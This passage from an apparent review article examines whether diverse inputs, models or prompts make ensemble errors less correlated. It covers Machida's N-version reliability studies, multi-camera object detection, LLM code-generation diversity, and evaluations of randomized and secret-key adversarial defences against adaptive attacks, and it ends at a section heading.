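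Networks with different inputs can also be used to train each other. In co-training, each network labels new images, and both then train on the labels that either network gave with the most confidence. With 1,000 labelled STL-10 images, a final network trained on labels from a Canny network and a BagNet reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for one trained on labels from two standard networks. With 4,000 labelled images, labels from the Canny network and BagNet gave the lower accuracy, 77.4% compared with 78.9%. Co-training also makes the two networks' errors more alike than they were at the start.

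### Clean images and damaged ones

In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (2021), Yeo, Kar and colleagues wanted networks that could handle images unlike their training data, such as blurred, noisy or badly compressed ones. They converted each image into seven other forms, including edges, greyscale, and smoothed and sharpened versions, then trained one network on each form and an eighth on the original. Different kinds of damage affect these forms differently. When the networks estimated the orientation of surfaces in a room, the smoothed images helped most with noise and the sharpened ones with low contrast.

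For tasks like this, which require a number for every pixel, each network also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The ensemble weights each prediction by the inverse of its estimated variance. If one network's estimated typical error at some pixel is 1 and another's is 3, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. This works only if the estimates are accurate, and networks tend to underestimate their uncertainty on damaged images. Yeo and colleagues therefore gave each network extra training on distorted images, which raised its estimated uncertainty where its prediction was poor and kept the prediction nearly fixed. On other kinds of distortion, weighting by uncertainty worked better than a plain average, and the plain average often beat an ensemble of the same number of networks with different random starts.

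Their ImageNet experiment is the most useful one here because it leaves out the weighting and the extra training. Both ensembles average eight networks of the same architecture, ResNet-50, trained only on clean images:

| | Error on clean images | Error score on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 24.4% | 76.2 |
| Eight random starts | 21.5% | 70.4 |
| Eight forms of the image | 21.6% | 67.9 |

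Preprocessing gained nothing over random starts on clean images, but on damaged images it increased the benefit of having an ensemble from 5.8 points to 8.4, on a scale where an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. Yeo and colleagues don't report how many errors the members shared, but the pattern makes sense. Most clean images are already in a good form, so a member that sees only edges mainly loses information. Damaged images are more often hard because of their form.

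Later work applies a similar idea to event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. *Ensemble-Based Event Camera Place Recognition Under Varying Illumination* (2025) describes earlier ensembles that recognise places by combining predictions made from the same recording at several time resolutions. A fast movement that is blurred at one resolution may be sharp at another, much as noise that spoils an original photograph may matter less in a smoothed one.

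## Is it enough to transform the input at run time and keep the same model?

Transforming the input at run time is usually not enough. Giving one trained network several versions of an input takes few resources and corrects some borderline cases, but the network repeats most of its errors on every version. In an experiment with handwritten digits, shifting the images, rotating them or adding noise left 64% to 85% of the errors in place, and each change caused more errors than it corrected. Networks with different architectures shared fewer errors on the same images. With language models, where the prompt is the input, changing the model reduced shared failures more than changing the prompt, which had little effect.

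### One network, several versions

PolygraphMR and the other ensembles in the previous section train a separate network on each version of the input. A system that transforms the input only at run time can skip that training. It makes, say, three versions of each incoming image, runs the same network on all of them and combines the answers. This is the N-copy programming that Ammann and Knight proposed for ordinary software, with a trained network as the program. If the system averages the network's outputs, researchers usually call the method test-time augmentation.

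Averaging a network's predicted probabilities can produce the right label when a vote doesn't. Suppose the network gives the right label a probability of 45% on the original image and a wrong label 55%. On a slightly shifted copy, it gives the right label 70% and the wrong one 30%. A vote between the two predictions is a tie, but the average favours the right label by 57.5% to 42.5%.

Running one network on three versions of an input takes about three times as much computation as running it on one, just as running three networks would. However, there is only one network to train, store and update. An engineer can also add transformations to a system already in use.

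### Why the same weights repeat the same errors

Eckhardt and Lee's result also applies to this design if we replace the difficulty function with q(x), the probability that one fixed network fails on a randomly transformed version of input x. The variance of q is then the amount by which the probability of coincident failures exceeds its value under independence.

For a fixed network and small transformations, that variance is close to its maximum. A small change to the input alters the network's answer only if the input lies near a boundary between two labels, so q is 0 or 1 for most inputs. Retraining moves the boundaries, so it can change the answer on more inputs.

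For example, suppose a network fails on every transformed version of 1% of inputs, on 30% of the versions of another 2%, and on no version of the rest. Its error rate is 1.6%, and the correlation between its errors on two versions of the same input is 0.73. A majority vote over three versions lowers the error rate to 1.43%, and no number of versions can lower it below 1%.

The vote helps here because the network is right on most versions of a borderline input, so the vote can correct an error on the original. If the network failed on 70% of the versions of those inputs, its error rate would be 2.4%, and a vote of three would raise it to 2.57%.

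Stronger transformations change more of the network's answers, but they also produce images unlike the training data, so the network makes more errors. Training on transformed images would reduce those errors. But the better the network learns to give the same answer for every version of an image, the fewer errors combining those answers can correct.

### Input diversity and model diversity

Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba put the two designs into one reliability model. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, defined a measure for each:

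- For model diversity, α is the number of inputs on which both models fail, divided by the number on which the more reliable model fails.
- For input diversity, β is the probability that a model fails on the second version of an input, given that it failed on the first.

A lower β means more diversity. If the two versions have the same error rate f, then β = f + r(1 − f), where r is the correlation between their errors. β is also the average of Q, which in Ammann and Knight's retry model is the chance that a re-expressed input fails again.

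If a system fails only when both of its outputs are wrong, two models with one input fail at a rate of α × f₁, where f₁ is the error rate of the more reliable model. One model with two inputs fails at a rate of β × f₁. For two models that each receive a different input, Machida derives

f₁ × [β × α + (1 − β) × (f₂ − α × f₁) / (1 − f₁)].

The first term covers second inputs that would also defeat the first model, and the second term covers the rest. With error rates of 20%, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, two models fail together on 10% of inputs, one model with two inputs on 8%, and two models with two inputs on 5.5%. Independent errors would give 4%. (Machida's shortened version of the formula gives 6%, because it drops a factor of (1 − β)/(1 − f₁).)

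These values of α and β are invented, so the example doesn't show that changing the input works better than changing the model. The mathematical model also assumes that the system succeeds whenever at least one output is right, but if two outputs conflict, something still has to choose between them.

### Shifted, rotated and noisy images

Machida measured the overlap in a second paper from the same year, *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*. A small convolutional network, trained on the MNIST digits, classified the 10,000 test images and three altered copies of each. One copy was shifted two pixels to the left, one was rotated by 20 degrees, and one had random noise. For comparison, Machida trained a fully connected network and a deeper convolutional one, and gave both the original images. The last three columns below follow from the published totals:

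| Second version | Its errors | Repeats the original's errors | Fixes | Spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, shifted image | 393 | 70 of 109 | 39 | 323 |
| Same network, rotated image | 691 | 76 of 109 | 33 | 615 |
| Same network, noisy image | 128 | 93 of 109 | 16 | 35 |
| Fully connected network, original image | 155 | 56 of 109 | 53 | 99 |
| Deeper network, original image | 89 | 46 of 109 | 63 | 43 |

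The shifted and original versions share 70 errors, but would share about four if the errors were independent. The noisy and original versions share 93, compared with the one or two expected from independent errors.

The error correlation is misleading in this comparison. The network's errors on the original images have a correlation of 0.33 with its errors on shifted images and 0.26 with its errors on rotated ones. Both are lower than its correlations with the two other architectures, 0.42 and 0.46. But the network makes over six times as many errors on rotated images as on the originals, so the correlation for rotated images can't exceed 0.39. On rotated images it repeats 70% of the errors it made on the originals, while the deeper network repeats 42%.

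To describe larger groups, Machida uses two measures. Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one version gets right, and certainty is the share that every version gets right. Coverage limits what any rule for choosing among the answers can achieve. Machida repeated the experiment on 2,520 photographs of Belgian traffic signs:

| Versions | Digits: coverage | Digits: certainty | Signs: coverage | Signs: certainty |
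|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, original image | 98.91% | 98.91% | 94.84% | 94.84% |
| One network, original and three altered images | 99.57% | 90.27% | 96.55% | 65.83% |
| Three architectures, original image | 99.71% | 97.66% | 97.46% | 87.26% |

Three architectures give at least one right answer on more inputs than one network does with four versions of the image, and they disagree far less often on inputs that the first network already gets right. The stop signs are an extreme case. The original network got three of 45 wrong, and altering the images corrected none of these errors. For 29 of the other 42, it got at least one altered version wrong. The fully connected network got all 45 right.

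High coverage doesn't mean that a vote will work. Machida shows that a vote of three beats its best member only if that member fails alone more often than the other two fail together on inputs it gets right. Machida tested this on images of digits with a convolutional network, a random forest and a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes). The convolutional network failed alone on 20 images, while the other two failed together on 104 that it got right. The vote therefore made 193 errors, while the network made 109.

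Machida did not report a vote over altered images, but the published totals limit how well one could do. A vote over the original, shifted and rotated digits could fix at most 33 errors. It would turn at least 74 right answers into wrong ones, because many of the shifted and rotated errors must fall on the same images, given that all four versions together fail on only 973 different images. If any two wrong answers count as a failure, as they do for Machida, the vote would make at least 150 errors.

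Machida also suggests using disagreement as a warning. If the system answers only when the model gives the same answer for all four versions of a digit, it catches at least 66 of the 109 errors, but it also rejects 864 right answers. With three architectures, the same rule catches at least 80 errors and rejects only 125 right answers. Machida recommends trying altered inputs before building more models because altering inputs takes so little effort. That is reasonable as a test, but the extra models did better in these results.

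### A second camera is different

A computed transformation can't add information to an image. If a van hides a pedestrian, every shifted or sharpened copy will lack the pedestrian too. A second camera mounted half a metre to the side might capture the pedestrian. Machida's theoretical paper gives two cameras as its example of input diversity, while the digit experiment used computed changes, so evidence about one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

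In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) used a driving simulator to test object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it, on views from separate cameras. They placed five cameras at the front of a simulated car, one in the centre and the others 0.3 or 0.6 metres to either side, and recorded 2,000 images from each. They compared a system that ran the same detector, YOLOv8n, on up to five camera views with one that ran up to five different detectors on the centre view.

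Takahashi, Machida and Wen had used coverage and certainty for three-version image classifiers in 2022. For detection, the original definitions are crude, since a version that misses one of ten objects counts as wrong on the whole image. Nagao and Machida therefore count individual objects. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog, coverage is two thirds and certainty one third. They calculate each share within every image and then average over the images:

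| Versions | Cameras: coverage | Cameras: certainty | Detectors: coverage | Detectors: certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 76.7% | 90.4% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 73.9% | 93.2% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 68.7% | 95.6% | 62.8% |

Two detectors cover as much as five cameras. But the object-based measure is flawed because it includes false detections in the total and counts them as covered if only one version makes them. Suppose a detector misses two of ten objects, so coverage is 80%. If a second detector misses the same two and reports five objects that don't exist, the total becomes 15. The detectors share only two errors, so coverage rises to 87% even though the second detector found nothing new.

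The older measure, based on whole images, avoids this problem and shows a smaller difference. Its coverage is 68.9% for one version, 74.2% for five cameras and 77.1% for five detectors. With only two versions, adding a second camera gives slightly higher coverage (71.3%) than adding a second detector (71.0%).

Combining the cameras' detections made the results worse. The centre camera alone reached a mean average precision of 0.522, a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Keeping every detection from all five cameras gave 0.387, and keeping only those that at least half of the cameras supported gave 0.374. Combining four detectors instead, and keeping the detections that at least half of them supported, raised the score to 0.609, from 0.588 for the best single detector.

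The comparison is probably biased against the cameras. Nagao and Machida scored every view against the objects visible from the centre, and counted a detection only if the area shared by its box and the true box was at least half the area they covered together. If a camera is moved sideways but kept parallel, an object shifts in the image by a fraction of its width equal to the camera's offset divided by the object's real width, at any distance. With an offset of 0.6 metres, the box of a car 1.8 metres wide moves by a third of its width, which reduces the overlap to exactly one half. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, the overlap is below one half even with an offset of 0.3 metres.

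Nagao and Machida don't describe any correction for this shift. If they made none, many correct detections in the side views would count as both a miss and a false detection, which would help explain why the outermost cameras scored only 0.206 and 0.243 on their own. A system that matched objects by their position on the road could make better use of the same views.

Consecutive video frames also provide real variety. DiverseAV, the system in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, sends successive sensor readings alternately to two copies of the driving software. The readings differ slightly, but the right driving decision rarely changes between them, so a large disagreement between the copies suggests a fault. The system is meant to detect hardware faults, not errors that the driving software learned in training.

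### Redundancy against hardware faults

Safety-critical systems often run the same computation two or three times and compare the results. Normally, a difference of even one bit is treated as a fault. In *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, Caro, Brando and Abella (2024) point out that object detection doesn't need an exact match, because two outputs with slightly different confidence values can both be correct if they report the same objects. Each run can therefore receive a slightly different input.

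Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain DIVRED* page describes two aims for this method: to tolerate random hardware faults and to reduce the effect of the model's own inaccuracies. Transformations suit the first aim well. Comparing outputs reveals a fault in one copy even if all the copies receive the same image. But if the same fault affects the same operation in every copy, identical inputs can produce identical wrong outputs, which the comparison can't detect. Different inputs make the copies compute with different numbers, so the fault is less likely to have the same effect on each.

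The published software, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), runs two or three copies of a detector called YOLOv4 with its original weights. It offers 17 transformations:

- horizontal and vertical flips, shifts in four directions, and rotations in two
- two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, and random removal of pixels
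- sharpening and three adjustments of brightness or contrast.

After a flip or a shift, the software maps the predicted boxes back to the original image's coordinates before combining them. It can combine the outputs by vote, average or maximum. Taking the maximum can recover an object that the model detects with confidence in only one copy of the image, but it can also let through a false detection from a single copy.

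The software simulates hardware faults by picking a random layer of the network and corrupting one operation in it, either in a single copy of the network or in all copies at once. Corrupting all copies tests the case where different inputs should matter most. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center group evaluated the method on street scenes from the driving data set KITTI and on photographs of people and vehicles from the general data set COCO.

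The second aim is harder, because every copy has the same weights. The sample settings are mild. A five-pixel shift is a much smaller fraction of a street photograph's width than a two-pixel shift is of a 28-pixel-wide digit's. Such small changes should make few right answers wrong, but they should also recover only objects that the detector was already close to finding. Vertical flips are less mild, since the training data will have included few upside-down cars.

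Success against hardware faults is therefore no evidence of success against the model's learned errors. Unlike random faults, those errors usually depend on how difficult the image is.

### Changing the prompt

A language model's input is a prompt, so changing the prompt is the equivalent of transforming an image. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, the 2026 study that introduced redundancy effectiveness, compared changing the prompt with changing the model. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 contest problems. Each model received three kinds of prompt: a direct instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. These prompts differ more than simple rewordings would.

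The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a group of three 90% and a group of five 91%. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain expected under independence, and groups of five 44%. The result depended on what the programs in a group had in common:

| What all programs in the group share | Gain achieved, three programs | Gain achieved, five programs |
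|---|---|---|
| Kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Model | 27% | 24% |

Groups achieved 44% whether they mixed at least two kinds of prompt, two languages or two models. Mixing prompts therefore added only two or three percentage points, while mixing models added 17 to 20.

The last row is the closest equivalent of a run-time transformation. Its groups keep the same model but can vary in prompt and language, and they achieve only about a quarter of the expected gain. The first row looks better because programs written from the same kind of prompt usually come from different models.

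The overlap in failures shows the same pattern. For each pair of programs, the study calculates how many standard deviations the number of shared failures is above the number expected under independence. This score averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests. With ten such tests per problem, the score is three times the error correlation, so the average correlation was about 0.68. Using different kinds of prompt lowered the score by only 0.03 (about 0.01 in correlation), while using different models lowered it by 0.36 (about 0.12 in correlation).

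On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average score rose to 3.39. The study presents this as stronger dependence, but most of the increase probably comes from the larger number of tests, about 21 edge cases per problem. The score grows with the square root of one less than the number of tests. The correlation itself rose only to roughly 0.77.

Some pairs of models did much better than average. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, and groups of three programs from these two models achieved 59% of the expected gain. But groups from the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier models, so the exact figures may not apply to the best systems of late 2026.

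Programs that fail in different ways can also share a mistake. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, determining whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the arrangement of the values. Voting among such programs can still help when they fail on different tests, but a new input may make them fail together.

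The same model can also receive a different task, such as reviewing code it wrote. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, hypothesizes that the reviewer will miss the flaws that the writer tends to produce, because both roles depend on the same training. Ghanem proposes testing this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on flaws the writer produced by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and a higher ratio would mean that the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots.

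## Do the networks still fail together when someone chooses the input to fool them?

The networks usually do fail together if the attacker knows how the ensemble works. Several systems that combine transformed versions of an input seemed to resist attack until more careful attacks fooled them on most images. In the most extreme case, a system's accuracy was 71% under one attack and 6% under a better one. Secret transformations have done well in their designers' own tests, but the designers assumed that the attacker never learns the secret.

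### Searching for shared failures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a network get it wrong. Tests normally limit the size of the alteration. A common limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, meaning that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that a network labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within the limit.

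Error correlation is an average over ordinary inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs that cause errors. An attack on an image is possible if any permitted alteration makes the whole ensemble wrong. Suppose that for every image, one in a billion permitted alterations fools all three members of an ensemble. A test on 10,000 ordinary images would almost certainly miss this, and the members' errors might look independent. An attacker who could find those alterations would fool the ensemble every time.

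Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, draw the same distinction between human and machine vision. People and networks agree on most images, including noisy ones, but they may not agree on all images, and only an active search can find the exceptions.

### Why an alteration made for one network fools another

Transfer occurs when an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. It can happen even between networks with different architectures. A simplified calculation shows that the networks need to have little in common for transfer to occur.

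Suppose networks A and B each compute a score for "cat" as a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph. All the weights have the same size, but some are positive and some negative. The most harmful alteration for A changes every value by the maximum permitted amount, in whichever direction lowers A's score. If each change lowers the score by one unit, A's score falls by 3,072 units. If B's weights have the same sign as A's for 60% of the values, then 60% of the changes lower B's score and 40% raise it, for a net fall of about 614 units. Random noise of the same size would typically change B's score by only about 55 units, the square root of 3,072. A slight overlap in what two networks rely on therefore creates a shared weakness that would hardly show up in tests with random noise.

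An attacker who knows both networks can do more damage. Where the signs agree, one change harms both. Where they disagree, the attacker can use half of the values to lower A's score and the other half to lower B's, and these changes cancel out. Both scores then fall by 60% of the maximum, or by 50% if the two sets of weights are unrelated and agree only half of the time. With unrelated weights, an alteration made for A alone would not transfer to B, yet one made for both and twice as large could harm each network as much as the original harmed A. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but the example shows why low transfer between members doesn't make an ensemble safe.

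A transformation reduces this shared weakness only if it changes which features a member relies on. Smoothing a photograph of a cat, for instance, preserves most of the evidence that it shows a cat. Rotating the vector of pixel values preserves all of it. For a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent, such a rotation has no more effect than a new random initialization. Adversarial examples should therefore transfer as easily to a member trained on rotated inputs as to one trained on the originals.

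In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three detectors, which are programs meant to recognise altered images, and measured how often examples made to evade one also evaded another. The first detector received the image itself, the second the activity of a classifier's inner layers, and the third the activity of its final hidden layer. Examples made to evade either of the first two also evaded the third more than 90% of the time. Examples made for the third evaded the others only about 20% of the time, and examples made for one of the first two evaded the other 43% or 51% of the time, depending on the direction. The detectors shared weaknesses despite receiving different inputs, but many examples that evaded one didn't evade another.

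### Defences the attacker doesn't fully know

In *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi (2021) combined an ordinary trained network with others that were each trained on a different random projection of the images. The ensemble summed the predicted probabilities of all the networks. Under the strongest attack on MNIST digits, the original network was 0.7% accurate, while the ensemble was between 50% and 60% accurate. More projections gave better results.

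Carbone and colleagues made all the adversarial examples for the original network alone. The attacker knew that network completely but took no account of the projections. The experiment therefore measures how well the examples transfer to the ensemble, and some of them transferred badly to other networks too. On CIFAR-10 photographs, one attack reduced the original network's accuracy from 77% to 0%, while the best ensemble got 59% of the altered images right. A single network trained to resist a different attack got 82% of them right. Testing a second ordinary network with a new random start would have helped show how much of the ensemble's resistance came from the projections.

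Other defences keep the transformation secret. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, gave each ensemble member its own secret key, which determined how the system transformed that member's images in training and use. The attacker knew the architecture and the training data, but not the keys or the values computed inside the system.

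Their first version shuffled the pixels in a secret order. With one member, the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 47%, compared with 21% for an ordinary network. The error on the adversarial examples was between 47% and 48%, so with the shuffle the attack had almost no effect, even on a single member. Using 25 members lowered both error rates to about 39%, mainly by correcting ordinary errors.

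A better version split each image into wave patterns of different frequencies, reversed a secret selection of them, and converted the result back into an image. This kept neighbouring pixels related, and accuracy on unaltered images recovered. An ensemble of 15 networks had an error of 19% on unaltered images and 21% to 23% under attack, while the same attacks fooled an ordinary network every time.

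Shuffling pixels and reversing wave patterns are both rotations or reflections. For a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent, keeping the transformation secret would therefore offer no more protection than keeping the random initial weights secret. An attacker could train an ordinary network and use it to make the adversarial examples. The networks in this experiment lost accuracy when their pixels were shuffled, so they evidently relied on the arrangement of the pixels, and keeping the transformation secret could give them more protection.

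In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) used a single network and transformed small blocks of each image with a secret key. The blocks stay in place, which helps preserve accuracy. Their best version encrypted pixel values in blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. The attacker knew the network's weights and the algorithm but had to guess the key.

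The designers of these three defences reported the following results:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | What the attacker lacked or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues, 15 projections | MNIST | 97% | 60% | The projections |
| Carbone and colleagues, 12 projections | CIFAR-10 | 63% | 59% | The projections |
| Taran and colleagues, 15 members | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 77% to 79% | The keys and internal values |
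| AprilPyone and Kiya, one network | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | The key |
| AprilPyone and Kiya, one network | ImageNet | 72% | 71% | The key |

The attacks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. AprilPyone and Kiya's figures are close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on unaltered images, which was 95% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. But the two researchers also assume that the attacker can't observe the network's answers when it uses the correct key. That is hard to guarantee in a self-driving car, one of their examples, because the car applies the key itself and anyone can watch how it responds to a sign.

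A follow-up, *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), addresses attackers who learn only from a system's answers. It trains several networks with different keys and combines their outputs by voting. The ensemble did better than earlier key-based defences against three such attacks. The additional networks may add protection that a single key doesn't, but the attacker still doesn't have the keys.

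*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) states the principle behind such defences, which is that the defender's advantage comes from information the attacker lacks. It also warns that keeping a key secret may not be easy. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that a defender can replace the key but must then retrain the network.

*ATHENA* (2020) trains a separate network on each of many varied transformations and combines their predictions. It uses many because different transformations helped against different attacks, and it was difficult to find two or three that worked against all of them. This is a sensible response to a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker who knows the member networks can design a new attack for that particular combination.

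### When the attacker knows the defence

Warren He and colleagues asked whether several weak defences could be combined into a strong one. They tested three combinations against an attacker who knew the whole system.

Feature squeezing runs the same classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the three outputs differ too much, the system reports an attack. Its designers reported that it told altered images from unaltered ones with 99.74% accuracy when attackers ignored the defence. An attack by He and colleagues, designed with knowledge of the defence, evaded it on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the three outputs differed less for adversarial examples (average score 0.168) than for ordinary photographs (0.225). Disagreement between the outputs can warn of ordinary errors, but an attacker can search for images on which the outputs agree.

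A second ensemble combined a network that recognised all ten digits with 20 specialists that each recognised some of them. The attack again succeeded on every image, and all the relevant members agreed on the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The third combination used the three detectors described above and reported an attack if any of them did.

Combining defences did force the attacker to alter the images more. He and colleagues measured the alteration as the square root of the summed squared changes, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1:

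| Defence | Images | Average alteration without it | Average alteration with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of the image | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Three versions of the image | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialist networks | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

He et al. still considered these alterations small, and imperceptible on CIFAR-10. Most of the increase for the three versions of MNIST images came from reducing the images to black and white, which alone raised the required alteration to 3.86.

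Three versions might be too few. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed BaRT, a defence with 25 kinds of transformation, including noise, blur, zooming and colour changes. For each image, it chooses up to ten at random and applies them in random order and at random strengths. One network, trained on images transformed this way, then classifies the result. Raff and colleagues could defeat each transformation individually, but they expected that no single alteration to an image would fool the network under every possible combination.

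NVIDIA's account of the joint project, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels. Under attack, BaRT labeled 36% of images correctly with ten transformations and 16% with five, while an ordinary network of the same architecture got none right. The often-quoted 24-fold improvement compares BaRT with an adversarially trained network (one whose training data included adversarial examples), which got 1.5% right. On unaltered images, BaRT reduced accuracy from 76% to 65%.

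The attacker in these tests knew the transformations but not the random choices made for each image, and used the best methods of the time. The attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of NVIDIA's specialised machines. The evaluation was a serious attempt to break the defence, but later work revealed a flaw in the attack.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT because the original code wasn't public, and tested it on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 52% under an attack like the original one. That attack approximated the transformations so badly that ignoring them worked better. Accuracy fell to 25% when the attack used accurate information about most of the transformations. This shows that the original method overestimated the defence, but the 25% doesn't directly correct the 36%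 on ImageNet, since the task has ten classes instead of 1,000 and the limit on alterations may differ.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind they could. They used 33 transformations and tuned how often and how strongly each one applied with an automated search. For each image, the system averaged the network's outputs over several random combinations of transformations. They describe this as an ensemble whose members share the same weights but receive different transformations, so an attack has to transfer from the combinations the attacker tries to those the system later draws. On the ten ImageNet classes, their improved attack transferred so well that accuracy fell to 6%. Nearly all of the random combinations therefore shared a weakness the attacker could find.

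On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 30% under the same attack, only slightly below the 34% under an older one. The transformations may have provided some real protection, since an ordinary network's accuracy under attack was 0%. But adversarial training protected a single network better, giving 45% to 47% under attack with about the same accuracy on unaltered images. Combining adversarial training with the random transformations gave 41%, so adding randomness didn't help.

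*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes BaRT as one of the few defences that remained robust against attacks designed for them. That is hard to reconcile with these results, at least for large photographs. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) had already noted that BaRT's original evaluation used only ImageNet and left out attackers who see only the system's answers.

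### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence gives one network four versions of each image at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, small shifts, and changes of colour and contrast. Several layers of the network each make a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. The rule limits the influence of any one prediction by using, for example, the third-highest score for each label instead of the average.

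The system combines several layers because their errors seemed to differ. When an attack made the full network mistake a dog for a car, the intermediate layers still mostly recognised a dog. But that attack targeted only the network's final answer. An attacker who wants to fool the combined system will target all the layers, and the experiment doesn't show how well they resist that.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of automated attacks, which assumes full access to the network but is not tailored to a particular defence.

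Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with its published code and attacked it with full knowledge of the design. The table compares their results with those for random transformations. "First attack" means AutoAttack for the multi-resolution system and an older method for the others:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under the first attack | Under the stronger attack |
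|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT, rebuilt | Ten ImageNet classes | 88% | 52% | 25% |
| Tuned random transformations | Ten ImageNet classes | 89% | 71% | 6% |
| Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 34% | 30% |
| Multi-resolution system | CIFAR-10 | 89% | 62% | 11% |
| Multi-resolution system | CIFAR-100 | 64% | 48% | 14% |

In all five cases, the attacker knew everything except the system's random choices. The defences were just as weak during the first attacks, but those attacks failed on many images because randomness and the way of combining predictions made it hard to find the harmful alterations that existed. This problem is called gradient masking, because attacks usually use gradients to work out which small changes to an image will do the most damage.

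Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images per data set, but that is enough to establish drops this large. The first version of their report overstated the drops because a programming error allowed alterations up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. The re-evaluation doesn't cover the larger and adversarially trained models behind Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best results, because those models were not public.

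### Protection that doesn't depend on a secret

A secret transformation may be useful if attackers can't obtain the key or learn enough from the system's answers. But its success doesn't show that the networks have separate weaknesses. To test that, the attacker must know every key and transformation, so they can search for a change to the input that fools all the networks.

At the end of 2024, Zhang and colleagues listed three established approaches to making networks robust: adversarial training, methods that prove a limit on how far an attack can succeed, and randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing is itself a vote over transformed inputs. It trains one network on noisy images, then makes many copies of each new image, perhaps 1,000, adds different random noise to each copy, and combines the network's predictions.

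Randomized smoothing works even though all the answers come from the same weights, because it doesn't need the noisy versions to fail independently. A small alteration only slightly shifts the range of noisy images that the system is likely to produce, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a label wins a share p of the votes over all possible noise, no alteration of length less than

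σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can remove its majority. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length is the measure that He and colleagues used. The system has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the guarantee covers alterations up to a length of 0.58. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an alteration of length 1.74, three times as long. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system, but in this example it doesn't cover all the alterations that the tests above allowed. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger alterations, but also make the images harder to classify.

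## Where do the gains stop, and do other sources of diversity do better?

Some other sources of diversity reduce the correlation between networks' errors more than most input transformations do, but on image tasks none makes the errors nearly independent unless the networks also become much less accurate. Different training data usually helps most, a different architecture helps less, and a new random start helps least. In a large comparison on ImageNet, two networks that differed only in their random start had an error correlation of about 0.77, and the most different pair of similar accuracy still had a correlation of about 0.37. The gains stop when the remaining errors are on inputs that are hard for every network, or when the change that makes errors less correlated lowers the members' accuracy too much.

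### Training data, architecture and starting weights

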